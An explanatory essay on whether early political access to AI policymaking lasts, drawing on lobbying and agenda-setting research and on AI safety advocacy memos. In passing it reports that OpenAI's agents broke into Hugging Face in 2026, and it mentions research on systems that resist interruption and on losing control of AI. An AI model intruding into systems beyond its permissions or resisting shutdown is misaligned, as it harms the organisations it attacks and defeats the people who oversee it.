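# Does early political access to AI policymaking last, and does it shape later policy?

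## What early political access to AI policy means

In AI policy, early political access means the contact with officials that people and organisations gained before governments treated advanced AI as a danger. Governments began to ask outsiders about AI in earnest in the mid-2010s, when most officials associated it with research budgets, driverless cars and jobs. Some of those outsiders worried that AI systems might one day cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because their makers lost control of them. They spent years explaining this to people who had little reason to act on it. Governments now have more reason to act, but it is unclear whether those years of explaining achieved anything.

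A hypothetical adviser at a small London charity briefs a handful of civil servants on AI risk in 2021, as some real people did. They read her notes, and one has started calling her when a minister asks a difficult question. Hardly anyone else is competing for that official's time. Her funder wants to know what the relationship will be worth in 2026, when AI may be far more capable and far more senior people may have taken an interest. If it will be worth a great deal, she should get to know more civil servants now, while it is easy. If it will be worth nothing, the money should go to research or public campaigning, or be saved until then.

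### Access, influence and leverage

The funder's question combines several things that can occur separately. Access means being able to reach the officials who decide and be heard by them. Political scientists tend to picture a gatekeeper, such as a civil servant or a politician, whom the outsider has to get past.

Influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without a particular person or group. A friendly meeting does not show that anyone caused such a change. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, use the word to mean control over political outcomes. In their sense, a group has influence if it brings the official position, or the way officials carry it out, closer to what the group wanted.

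Leverage is the ability to obtain influence when one wants it, from any source, such as trust, office, money, votes, knowledge or control of the technology. Durability is how long access, influence or a policy survives changes of staff, government and public mood. Salience is how much attention the public, the press and senior politicians give an issue. Dür and De Bièvre expect high salience to make it harder for special interests to influence policy, since legislators who defy voters on an issue they are following may lose votes at the next election. They also say that campaigners sometimes raise an issue's salience on purpose. Both are hypotheses drawn from earlier literature, and neither establishes how a small charity with a frightening message would fare.

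Access, influence, leverage and salience can each exist without the others. The adviser has access in 2021, but she has no influence if the officials thank her and write the document they would have written anyway. A company that has never met those officials may have influence if they drop a proposal because they expect the company to object. European farm lobbies are a real example, since the European Commission probably anticipates their reaction before it proposes any reform of farm subsidies. The company keeps its leverage even in years when it wants nothing and changes nothing. If the adviser does get a paragraph into a government strategy and all her contacts change jobs within two years, her influence outlasts her access. AI can also be salient enough to appear on every front page while no officials call the adviser.

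### When a government starts to see danger

Governments rarely announce that they have come to see AI as dangerous, so the period "before AI is seen as dangerous" has no obvious end date. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, suggests a workable test. The Council, which coordinates science policy across the American executive branch, considered the fear that machines might come to exceed human understanding and control. It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. By that reasoning, a government sees AI as dangerous once it adopts policies that it would not adopt if the fears were unfounded.

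Britain in 2021 shows how much can happen short of that line. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* aimed to spread AI across the whole economy to raise growth and productivity. In one sentence, the government also said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks whose goals differ from those of its makers. It promised to assess the risk and monitor progress. An adviser who had asked for such a sentence would have been delighted, but a government can assess and monitor something without believing that it is dangerous.

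Before 2023, senior politicians everywhere paid little attention to catastrophic risk from AI. Alarm came in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. That year Britain held an international summit on AI safety and set up the body that is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and President Biden signed an executive order that required the developers of the largest models to report to the government. Both governments retreated in 2025, when President Trump revoked that order and both countries took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes. Alarm returned in 2026, largely over what the newest models could do to computer networks.

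Officials, politicians and the public changed their views of AI at different times. A few British officials were willing to put the long-term risk in writing two years before their prime minister took it up. Public unease about AI grew in 2023 and persisted after politicians lost interest. Views have also changed on some hazards before others. Charbel-Raphael (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, judged in July 2026 that people had changed their minds about AI and cyberattacks after Mythos, a model developed by Anthropic, but not yet about biological weapons or loss of control. He co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and briefs ministers' offices in Paris, so he is well placed to know but also has an interest in officials needing more briefing. If he is right, an adviser who explains loss of control to officials in 2026 is still early.

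### Who had early access

The best public record of what people wanted at the start is the 161 responses the White House received when it asked for views on AI in the summer of 2016. Anybody could respond, so this was access in its weakest form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of very capable AI, picked out the responses that dealt with safety in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Its selection covers several of the relevant groups, and other documents from the period help with the rest.

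- AI safety advocates, meaning people and organisations who seek policy mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, wanted public money for research on keeping such systems under control. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford offered four topics that it called "shovel ready", one of which was how to interrupt a system that has an incentive to resist interruption. Their philanthropic funders wanted officials to understand the danger before it arrived.
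- Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, wanted research support and no rules yet. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested that public funding could help researchers tackle the problem early. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation", a remark that Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, quoted in order to disagree with it.
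- Technology investors wanted young companies to be able to build and sell AI products without asking permission first. Business lobbies made a similar case in public, and the US Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of what AI is.
- National security officials wanted AI for defence and intelligence, and wanted it before rival states had it. They were already on the inside, and they had money: Brundage and Bryson noted that much American funding for AI research came from defence and intelligence agencies, some of it for surveillance and for automating military decisions.
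- Academics wanted computing power, data and grants. Their professional bodies also wanted calm; the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked that nobody curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat".
- Civil rights groups wanted protection from automated decisions that discriminate, for instance in hiring, lending or policing. The National Science and Technology Council treated fairness and accountability as present concerns in 2016, which is more than it did for superintelligence.

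Early access could reach the highest level of government and still have little effect. In an interview that MIRI reproduced, President Obama said he and others had spoken to "folks like Elon Musk" who feared a superintelligent machine. He thought some prudence was in order and that there might be decades to work it out. He told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats.

### Why credit is hard to assign

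Showing that the adviser's work mattered means saying which policies would have been different without her, and usually nobody can. Charbel-Raphael lists more than a dozen outcomes in AI governance for which the people responsible are largely unknown, even to him. They include convincing Rishi Sunak, the prime minister behind the 2023 summit, that AI was risky, and getting provisions on general-purpose models into the European Union's AI Act. He estimates that 70 per cent of his own organisation's work is invisible, chiefly memos and letters for a single policymaker, and guesses that the share is about 90 per cent for policy work inside administrations. These are an insider's estimates, from an essay arguing that insiders deserve more attention. He is confident that none of the outcomes on his list happened by luck, but he partly agrees with a colleague who objected that public pressure may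 have created the conditions in which insiders could push at all.

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes several obstacles to measuring influence that would remain even if every meeting were public. A group can act through direct lobbying, campaigns aimed at public opinion, influence over who is appointed to make the decisions, or structural power, which is the influence a business has simply because officials care where it invests. A researcher who counts meetings misses the last three. A group may also have had influence even though it dislikes the final policy, because it prevented a worse one. And a group that shaped a proposal while officials were still drafting it has no need to lobby later, so a researcher who studies only the later stages will conclude that it had no influence. This last obstacle bears directly on early access, because earlier influence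 leaves less evidence.

The usual methods of measuring influence give different results for the 2016 episode. The Council dismissed long-term fears but also recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. MIRI called the result "very promising" and noted that the government had cited one of its papers. One method compares the outcome with what each group wanted. By that measure MIRI won, and so did OpenAI, Bostrom's institute and the academics, all of whom had asked for safety research. Arguably the Chamber of Commerce won as well, since policy barely changed. Another method is to ask the people involved. Dür warns that groups exaggerate their impact to please their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while decision-makers insist that nobody influenced them. In European trade policy, campaigners and business lobbyists each complain of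 the other's power. The third method is to trace the steps from lobbying to decision. Here the only evidence is the citation, which shows that somebody drafting the document knew of the paper, but not what they would have written without it.

Even modest claims of success therefore call for some scepticism. In early 2021 Congress passed a defence law that included a plan for a "national research cloud", shared computing for academics. In *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Michael Sellitto, a former White House official who was by then HAI's deputy director, said the institute "can take some credit for the idea". That is probably fair, but it is Stanford's own account of its success, and the provision had no funding at the time. Sellitto also described Congress as thinking about national competitiveness,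 so legislators might have wanted such a cloud anyway.

Logeart (2025) compared organisations that lobby the European Union, matching those with and without access on measured characteristics. Organisations with access were more likely to lobby successfully, and the link was stronger for those with more meetings or higher-level contacts. She then used the turnover of policymakers between terms of office to study the reasons, and found that personal political connections accounted for most of the effect, ahead of the information lobbyists supply, their knowledge of the institutions or the quality of the organisation. Matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, and the study covers EU lobbying in general rather than AI policy. Still, the adviser's relationship with that official may well be useful, and she may lose that advantage when he leaves office.

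### Three views of what early access is worth

On one view, early access lasts and grows. Officials remember who helped them when the subject was obscure, rise to more senior posts, and turn to people they already trust when a crisis leaves no time to find new ones. In Charbel-Raphael's first-hand account, the outsider helps with whatever the official is working on that month, and weeks or months later the official calls with a question closer to the outsider's real concern. Policies adopted early may also shape later ones, since a government in a hurry tends to build on the office or rule it already has.

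The opposing view is that early access is gone by the time anyone needs it, because staff change jobs and governments lose power. Once the issue becomes prominent, senior politicians who have never heard of the adviser take over decisions from the civil servant who knew her, and better-funded groups start competing for influence. Even Charbel-Raphael, who favours working with the executive branch, concedes that such access most likely disappears on election day.

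The third view is that leverage belongs to whoever controls the technology, which means the companies that build the models, and the state if it chooses to take command of them. On this view, the other two sides are arguing about the wrong source of leverage. A government facing a dangerous AI system needs facts about the system and the cooperation of whoever can change it or switch it off, and an adviser with no model of her own can provide neither.

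The disagreement is partly about where influence over AI policy comes from and partly about how a crisis changes it. People who think access lasts expect a crisis to make old relationships more valuable, while those who think it fades expect those relationships to lose their value. A third view is that influence comes from controlling the technology, and that a crisis mainly reveals who already had it. Each view implies different advice. If access lasts, the adviser should spend 2021 getting to know officials. If it fades, she should prepare proposals for whoever holds office when the crisis comes. If influence depends on control of the technology, she might do better to apply for a job at one of the companies developing it.

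## The view that early access lasts and grows

Most published arguments for getting to know officials early were written as advice on choosing a career or a grant. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, published *Working in US AI policy* in 2019 and revised it in July 2023. Niel Bowerman, its AI policy specialist, and his colleagues thought that early decisions about AI might constrain later ones, so the most valuable work could be to spot a bad policy before its effects became obvious. They also thought that people who worked with officials on ordinary AI issues would earn trust they could draw on when harder issues arrived.

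Luke Muehlhauser reached a similar conclusion in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), though he started with less confidence. He ran the AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, and did not know which policies to ask for. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, he found little agreement even on whether slower AI progress would make the world safer. Open Philanthropy therefore spent some of the money on training and advice for people who might plausibly matter later. He suggested that individuals build credibility through many years of service and decide afterwards how to use it. This is an unusual argument for political work because it does not require knowing what to lobby for, though it assumes that credibility will keep its value until somebody works that out.

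### Dafoe's asset-decision model

Allan Dafoe, who then ran a research centre on AI governance at Oxford, set out the most careful version of this idea in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020). In his "asset-decision model", researchers first build up assets, including technical solutions, a shared view of the risks, and competent advisers with credibility and connections. These assets later help someone, perhaps a chief executive, a general or a head of state, to make an important decision well.

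Dafoe contrasted two ways of valuing research. Under the "product model", the value of research lies in its written answers, as with a project to develop a vaccine. Under the "field-building model", most of the value comes from researchers learning the subject, meeting each other, gaining authority and training successors. He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than the written product. He gave no calculation for this figure, so it is best read as meaning most of the value.

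Dafoe's reason was that any blueprint for international control of AI drafted many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". The attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946 depended on Soviet bargaining, American opinion and the quirks of a few men, which nobody could have foreseen years earlier. It needed experts who could adapt what they knew to the problem at hand and who had trusted access to the people in power. If Dafoe is right, the memo that the London adviser wrote in 2021 will be close to useless in a crisis, but she will have learned a good deal from writing it.

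The model groups knowledge with connections, although the adviser's knowledge would survive a change of officials better than her connections. Dafoe argued convincingly that such access would be useful when officials make a decision, but he offered no evidence that access gained years earlier lasts until then.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The later versions of the argument rely on the American political scientist John Kingdon. *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* recounts that he studied federal health care and transport policy and noticed a pattern in how subjects came to policymakers' attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described policymaking as three more or less separate streams.

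- In the problem stream, people come to regard some condition as a problem that the government should deal with. Journalists, experts and the public all compete to say what the problem is.
- In the policy stream, officials, academics and campaigners circulate solutions, criticise them and rework them. A proposal usually needs a long time to "soften", meaning that its supporters adjust it and others get used to it until enough of them can accept it.
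- In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and the balance of power between parties change what politicians are willing to do.

Major change becomes possible when somebody joins the three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who research Kingdon's framework, call this "coupling" and describe the policy window as an often fleeting opportunity to do it. They say the framework is meant for problems that people can think about in more than one way. For example, officials could treat a large cyberattack carried out with AI as a failure of network security, a hostile act by a foreign state, or a sign that companies cannot control their own systems, and each reading would favour a different law. Kingdon calls advocates who push a proposal or an idea "policy entrepreneurs", and they try to attach their own solution to the problem.

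Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows* lists some reasons that policy windows close, taken from a summary of Kingdon's book: the crisis passes, key people change jobs, no single alternative emerges, or those involved decide that the effort is going nowhere. Kingdon compared a policy window to the launch window of a space mission, because a crew that misses one may wait a long time for another. Hudson's *Policy Windows* reproduces a passage in which another scholar concludes that agendas depend on chance as well as power.

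The theory supports starting early because attention can arrive in a day, while an acceptable proposal takes longer to develop, so anyone who begins drafting after a disaster is probably late. It gives less support to building relationships early. A ready proposal needs a capable advocate when the window opens, but that advocate need not have written it or have known the minister for years. A change of key personnel can end an adviser's access and also close the window she was waiting for. In Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, the political scientist Paul Cairney notes that advocates can sometimes avoid the long process of making a proposal acceptable by finding a sympathetic audience elsewhere in the system, or by importing a solution with a good reputation in another country. He adds that policy entrepreneurs seem to have more opportunities where policymaking is on a smaller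 scale than in Washington, which may slightly improve latecomers' chances in smaller capitals.

The theory also calls for caution because it is so flexible that almost any successful campaign can be described afterwards as three streams meeting in a policy window. Cairney (2017) complained that most scholars apply Kingdon superficially, without connecting the concepts to their results.

### How access might grow

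The simplest mechanism is promotion. For the United States, 80,000 Hours used a crude model in which the average federal employee in Washington spends 6 per cent of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the rank just below the president's appointees. It guessed that its own readers would do better. It also thought the field needed at least 20 senior people, because at least that many senior offices were likely to deal with advanced AI. If about one entrant in ten reached a senior role, about 200 people would have to enter government to produce those 20. If the same odds applied to five officials whom the adviser briefed in 2021, and their careers were independent, the chance that at least one became senior would be about 41 per cent. That is quite high for a few meetings, though the official might by then no longer work on AI.

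80,000 Hours acknowledged this difficulty, saying that to take part in the key decisions, a person has to be lucky or predict which part of government will win the argument over who handles AI. It thought that the median person working on AI policy would have little social impact, but recommended the career because a few might have a great deal. A funder who supports hundreds of people can accept those odds more easily than a single adviser can.

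On this view, advocates gain trust over time as well as rank. Gab Sherman, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026), the first essay in a series on how AI safety advocates could prepare for a crisis, observes that members of Congress listen to trusted people close to them before outside experts. Those people are often their own staff, so advocates who have spent years getting to know the staff tend to get heard first. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* (2025) gives the example of COVID-19, which turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight. But officials might have called those specialists because they already knew them, or because they needed someone who understood epidemics, in which case an equally expert stranger would have done as well. Logeart's finding that personal connections explain most of the advantage of access in EU lobbying favours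 the first explanation, although she was not studying emergencies.

A prepared text can also have influence. Sherman recommends that advocates write proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation and sound enough to survive scrutiny, and circulate them until the relevant staff have seen them. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House, want governments to go further and prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties, with agreed red lines, that they could adopt quickly after an AI disaster. Dafoe expected plans made in advance to fail, but much of this apparent disagreement is about timing. He was writing about plans drafted many years ahead, and he accepted that written products matter more as a problem becomes urgent and clear. A draft that somebody revises every few months could therefore be useful even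 if a blueprint from 2021 would not be.

Governments also hire people they know. Each new American administration has thousands of political posts to fill, and 80,000 Hours notes that it often fills them from think tanks that share its outlook. Junior researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into government. If a crisis led to a new AI agency, people whom officials already knew would have an advantage in getting hired. But Wilkinson and colleagues found that crises speed up existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones. After the 2008 financial crisis, power went mainly to central banks, finance ministries and the G20, all of which already existed. They conclude that governments should give AI safety and security institutes formal crisis powers in advance. Advocates hoping to place people would then do better to focus on an existing institute than on a future agency.

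The last mechanism is that whoever defines a problem first may determine what counts as a solution. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that framing decides whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or a wider threat, and who is responsible for dealing with it. British policymakers framed COVID-19 as a security threat and could then use resources otherwise unavailable to them. Sherman wants AI safety advocates to circulate their own definitions beforehand so that companies and the press do not supply the definitions instead. The COVID-19 case shows that framing matters, but not that an early frame lasts, since the policymakers chose theirs during the emergency.

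Advocates could also spend years explaining loss of control to officials, only for a crisis to fit another group's definition of the problem better. The memo *You (yes you) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* (2026) urges AI organisations to plan for the moment when AI becomes the most important issue in politics. One reader replied that a wave of attacks using freely available models would lead politicians to treat AI as a security problem and crowd out concern about systems that pursue goals of their own.

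None of these mechanisms favours AI safety advocates in particular. Sherman counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending, and says that industry has already done much of the positioning he recommends. If access grows with use, industry's access may well be growing faster than the advocates'.

### Three laws passed after a crisis

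Sherman's strongest claim is that the content of American crisis legislation comes "almost entirely" from proposals already written, relationships already built and people already trusted. He supports this with three laws, each described in a few sentences, and presents his wider argument as a hypothesis he has yet to test.

His first example is the 2008 bank rescue, the Troubled Asset Relief Program. By his account, Congress passed it within days, largely on the basis of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. If so, the example is strong evidence for having a document ready but poor evidence for the value of outside access, because the Treasury's position in government already gave it a hearing and leverage.

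The second is the 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks to the government. Sherman says its drafters drew heavily on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which had published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack, a major breach of government networks, became public in 2020. He adds that the government implemented roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations over the following five years. Of the three, this example is the most encouraging for advocates, since outside experts sat on the commission. But Congress had created the commission, and its members included serving legislators who could vote for its ideas. The law also came more than a year after the hack, so a well-organised latecomer would have had time to contact lawmakers.

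Sherman's third case is the PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. He says that existing surveillance proposals, which had lacked enough political will to pass, became the core of the law. This closely matches Kingdon's theory, since a solution was already in circulation when the problem arrived. The case does not show whether anyone outside government had helped keep those proposals in circulation.

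Sherman concedes that in all three of his examples the legislation came from "internal government relationships". Outsiders may still have influenced the officials earlier. Someone could have persuaded the Treasury's drafters in 2007, for example, and Dür warned that influence at that stage leaves little evidence. But Sherman does not identify any such person, so his cases show officials using plans that officials had made or commissioned. An advocate could reasonably conclude from these cases that they should join the government, or get an idea into an official document before a crisis.

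The sample is also lopsided, because all three cases are crises that produced a law, and none involves well-connected people who had a plan ready and lost. Another reader of the checklist memo offered such a case from 2008, when economists, who have plenty of access in Washington, said how much larger the government's stimulus needed to be and the government did not provide that much. Wilkinson and colleagues also accept that not every crisis changes how governments act, and they chose cases that include a poor response as well as good ones.

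The memo's own examples are also insiders. Its author credits Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2008, with deep academic knowledge of financial panics, and says that Anthony Fauci immediately drew on 30 years of expertise and relationships when COVID-19 arrived. Fauci is a very good example of accumulated trust, but that trust took decades to build, and he was a civil servant whom politicians could not easily remove.

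### How much time the view needs

Nate Soares of MIRI has reported a version of this argument. He had pointed to governments' failures after COVID-19 as a reason to expect little from them on AI. Some people replied that advocates had only recently begun to work on pandemics and were too junior to get much done. They argued that if another pandemic came in 20 years, the same advocates would be far more senior and governments would respond better, and that the same would be true of AI.

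Soares had some sympathy for this argument but doubted that sensible advisers have much effect even when they are senior. The argument is also hard to test early, because its supporters can blame every failure in the first decade on inexperience. A funder would have to pay for most of the 20 years before learning whether they were right.

Whether 20 years are available depends on when the important decisions about AI are made. Muehlhauser wrote of an "AI crunch time", a period in which people make the decisions that most affect how advanced AI turns out. In 2021 he guessed that if there is one this century, it will most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last between 2 and 15 years. Someone who entered government in 2021 would then have had between 4 and 39 years to prepare. He gave no argument for the dates, and he noted that many of the decisive choices might come before the crunch.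 The checklist memo, written in early 2026, is much more urgent. It says that Anthropic expects something close to artificial general intelligence in two to three years and urges readers to plan for that possibility.

On that schedule, promotion does little for anyone starting now. For readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours now suggests shorter degrees, fellowships that place people in government quickly, and jobs in Congress, where a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. It still thinks building some experience and contacts is often worthwhile, unless a person is highly confident that artificial general intelligence will arrive very soon, by about 2027. People who followed the 2019 guide's advice straight away are better placed, with seven years of experience by 2026, though few will have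 reached the top.

Faster mechanisms would survive. An organisation can redraft a two-page bill in a week. The checklist memo recommends a detailed task list for each of the one to three most likely crises, updated twice a year, because its author expects that nobody will have time to think once a crisis begins. He had heard that such plans helped some people respond after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which is encouraging but second-hand evidence. Yet he says that his checklist works best for people who have already spent time getting to know the decision-makers, their staff and their staff's staff.

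So some early access would still be valuable under short timelines, but only access to people who are already close to power. The civil servant who calls the London adviser when a minister asks a difficult question is more useful to her than a promising graduate who may run a department in 2041, provided the civil servant is still in the job when the crisis comes.

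## The view that early access is gone by the time it is needed

An advocate can lose her access because officials leave, because public attention moves decisions to other people, or because her ties to one government count against her with the next.

### Turnover

Suppose an advocate in Washington has 30 contacts in the executive branch. Of these, 20 are political appointees, who owe their posts to the president's party, and 10 are career staff, who stay when the presidency changes hands. Four years later the other party wins the White House, and all 20 appointees leave. If 10 per cent of the career staff also leave each year, about 66 per cent of them (0.9 to the fourth power) remain after four years. The advocate has then kept about 7 of her original 30 contacts.

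These numbers are invented, but the election causes most of the lost contacts under almost any plausible assumptions. If career staff left at twice the rate, about 4 of the 10 would remain. If the advocate had known 10 appointees and 20 career staff instead, she would have kept about 13 contacts. Career staff also tend to leave one at a time, so their colleagues can introduce her to each successor, whereas the appointees all leave together and none of them is left to make introductions.

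Counting contacts probably understates the loss of access. Appointees usually have more authority to decide, while career staff mostly advise and draft. Some of the 7 who remain in government will also have moved to jobs unrelated to AI.

The risk of losing access is greater when it depends on very few people. Charbel-Raphael says the executive branch may have only three or four people who matter, all connected to each other, and he worries that relying on them creates a single point of failure. The London adviser faces less risk because a new British government replaces ministers and their political advisers but keeps the civil service. Her civil servant would probably stay on after an election, though he might still move to another post.

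### Why insiders do best when few people are watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has studied how insiders lose their advantage while keeping their contacts. His main finding is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (Culpepper 2010, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*).

*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, explains how he reached this conclusion. He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The rules differed greatly, but in each country they were the ones managers of large firms preferred, often despite substantial political opposition. Differences between the governing parties did not explain the results.

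Managers' main advantages were that they lobbied well and that legislators and reporters deferred to their expertise. Governments also put them on the committees that wrote the rules. In 1997, for example, a former chief executive chaired a Dutch corporate governance committee that had no union members. It made forty voluntary recommendations, which Dutch companies largely ignored. Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that the managers kept what they most wanted, their defences against takeovers.

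These advantages work only while voters are indifferent. When voters start to care about an issue, politicians can gain votes by taking it up, and business journalists have a reason to learn the technical details. The public may also demand something that the insiders oppose. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) describes a Swiss example. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the press revealed how much managers were earning even at failing companies. Campaigners started a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries". Business opposed it, but 67.9 per cent of voters approved it in 2013.

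According to American Affairs, Mark Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But American businesses tend to act together on issues that are already prominent, so this is weak evidence of how often companies succeed on less prominent ones.

An AI safety adviser in 2021 had some of the advantages of Culpepper's managers. She knew things that officials did not, and few others wanted to talk to those officials about AI. The theory may not be limited to companies, since Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, accepted evidence that powerful Danish trade unions also benefit from quiet deals. He added that populist politicians who attack experts weaken the deference these deals depend on. That would especially hurt an adviser whose only asset is expertise.

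But the managers Culpepper studied wanted to avoid public attention because voters might disagree with them, whereas AI safety advocates often want the public to worry. He wrote that groups with fewer economic resources could win on issues where they attracted public concern. More public attention could therefore make the adviser's access less valuable while making the policy she wants more likely. That would be a good outcome for a funder who cares about the policy, even if the money spent on access achieved little. For example, Charbel-Raphael thinks local opposition to data centres can undo the insider work of a $200 million political fund in the 2026 American midterm elections.

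Insiders do not always lose once an issue becomes prominent. Morgan and Ibsen note that businesses can still pay for sophisticated lobbying and threaten to invest elsewhere, and that Swiss companies used such warnings to defeat a proposed inheritance tax. The adviser can make no comparable threat. But some parts of a prominent issue may still get little public attention. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán campaigned loudly on immigration and national identity while his government kept quietly making agreements with foreign manufacturers. Similarly, a cabinet could argue in public about whether to ban an AI model while a few specialists decide how to test it. The adviser might keep her influence over the tests.

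### How decisions move to other institutions

A government can also take an issue away from the officials who used to handle it. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) call the arrangement that breaks down a policy monopoly, in which a small group of officials, experts and firms controls an issue while few others pay attention. In their book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, they planned to trace eight issues across the twentieth century using press coverage, congressional records and other data.

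One of their cases is pesticides. In 1957, officials at the US Department of Agriculture convinced others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed nearly all of the South from the air. People then associated pesticides with progress and the end of malaria, but within two decades they had come to associate them with cancer and toxic waste. Smoking and nuclear power also lost their good reputations. In their account, the arrangements that protect such industries can last for decades before they fail.

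In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones explain that a policy monopoly is held together by its image and its venue. The image is the set of ideas policymakers use to think about the issue, and the venue is the institution with authority to decide it. When the image is good and the venue is secure, officials can dismiss critics as uninformed or irresponsible.

The image can change quickly because most issues have many sides and people attend to only a few at once. A legislator who already knew that pesticides killed pests and might also harm people could change position just by giving the harm more weight. As the image worsens, rival institutions claim a role. Hostile newcomers damage the image further, which draws in more of them. Policymakers also prefer to spend their time on issues where something may happen, so once they expect others to act, a proposal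 that has been stuck for years can suddenly attract many supporters.

If AI followed this pattern, the London adviser's civil servant could keep his job and still call her, but no longer have a say in decisions. A department responsible for science and industry might lead on AI while ministers see it mainly as a source of growth. After a serious cyberattack, the security agencies and the prime minister's office would have a stronger claim to lead. Charbel-Raphael bet in 2026 that his readers, many of whom follow AI closely, had not known who the American national cyber director was before an episode involving Fable, one of Anthropic's models.

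The comparison with pesticides is limited because AI safety advocates never controlled AI policy. Technology companies and the departments that promote them had more to lose if AI's image worsened, so the advocates look more like the critics of pesticides than the officials who sprayed them. The advocates could gain from the change if they can reach the institutions that take over.

Baumgartner and Jones say that governments create and redesign institutions when attention is high, usually in ways that encourage some groups to participate and discourage others. These institutions remain after the public loses interest. As with Kingdon's policy windows, this is a reason to want access during the months when attention is high, though not necessarily for years beforehand.

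### Backlash

Early access can also become a liability. Suppose an advocate quietly helps a government write an AI policy, which the government announces as its own. The opposition attacks the policy, learns that she helped write it, and starts to see her as an ally of the other party. When the opposition takes office, its staff have a reason not to meet her, even if they would have agreed with her advice. She may then do worse than a newcomer with no contacts or enemies. A career official who still trusts her may also find it awkward to be seen taking her calls.

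An accusation of favouritism can do harm even if it is unfair. Morgan and Ibsen observe that when a government appears to favour business, the charge can quickly discredit those involved because it leads to suspicion of corruption and self-interest. Private briefings from an advocacy group funded by a few wealthy donors could attract the same suspicion.

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also works at an AI policy think tank, argued that AI safety advocates had damaged their own prospects by pushing for binding rules too early. He thought they had acquired the reputations of their allies, some of whom had other causes that were unpopular with business and the right. He also thought they had brought their opponents together. People who have fought one AI bill know each other and which attacks work, so they can organise faster against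 the next.

Leicht also thought that early warnings reduce advocates' credibility. Advocates usually say that a danger is uncertain, but busy officials remember the frightening scenario and forget the qualification. If the danger does not appear when they expect it, they may dismiss a later, better-supported warning. His example was AI-assisted pathogens, which some decision-makers came to see as a more urgent risk than the evidence then justified. He accepted that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, because waiting for clearer evidence would then mean acting too late.

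Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, replied to this argument in May 2025. He thought that any serious bill draws opposition once it is introduced, so delay does not avoid it. By his count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, most of whom would have had jobs even without an AI safety campaign. A bill takes months to pass, so they have plenty of time to notice it.

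This is a good answer about companies, which would oppose costly rules from anyone. It is less convincing about political parties, since a legislator with no commercial interest in AI may oppose a policy mainly because of who proposed it. Green-Lowe agreed that partisanship was a real concern but thought that advocates could avoid most of it with about four hours of training each. That seems optimistic, because even if training changes how advocates talk, opponents can still see which president signed the policy they worked on.

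Partisan labels may hinder policy change most when attention is highest. According to Karpf's *Book review billionaire backlash*, a recent book by Culpepper and Taeku Lee argues that politicians feel pressed to respond to a widely reported scandal, and that their response may change policy significantly if the scandal is not already seen as partisan. Even without that problem, scandals have a mixed record of leading to new policy, especially in the United States, according to the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, an interview with both authors.

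### Whether to work with governments or legislatures

AI safety advocates disagree about what to do if access is this fragile. Charbel-Raphael concedes that working through legislatures and public pressure is slower than working through the executive, but that the results last longer and are more likely to survive a hostile administration. He still concentrates on the executive because the European Union has already legislated on AI, and the president's office, the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide most of what is left to France. He finds it easier to talk to the two or three people who matter than to persuade a whole parliament.

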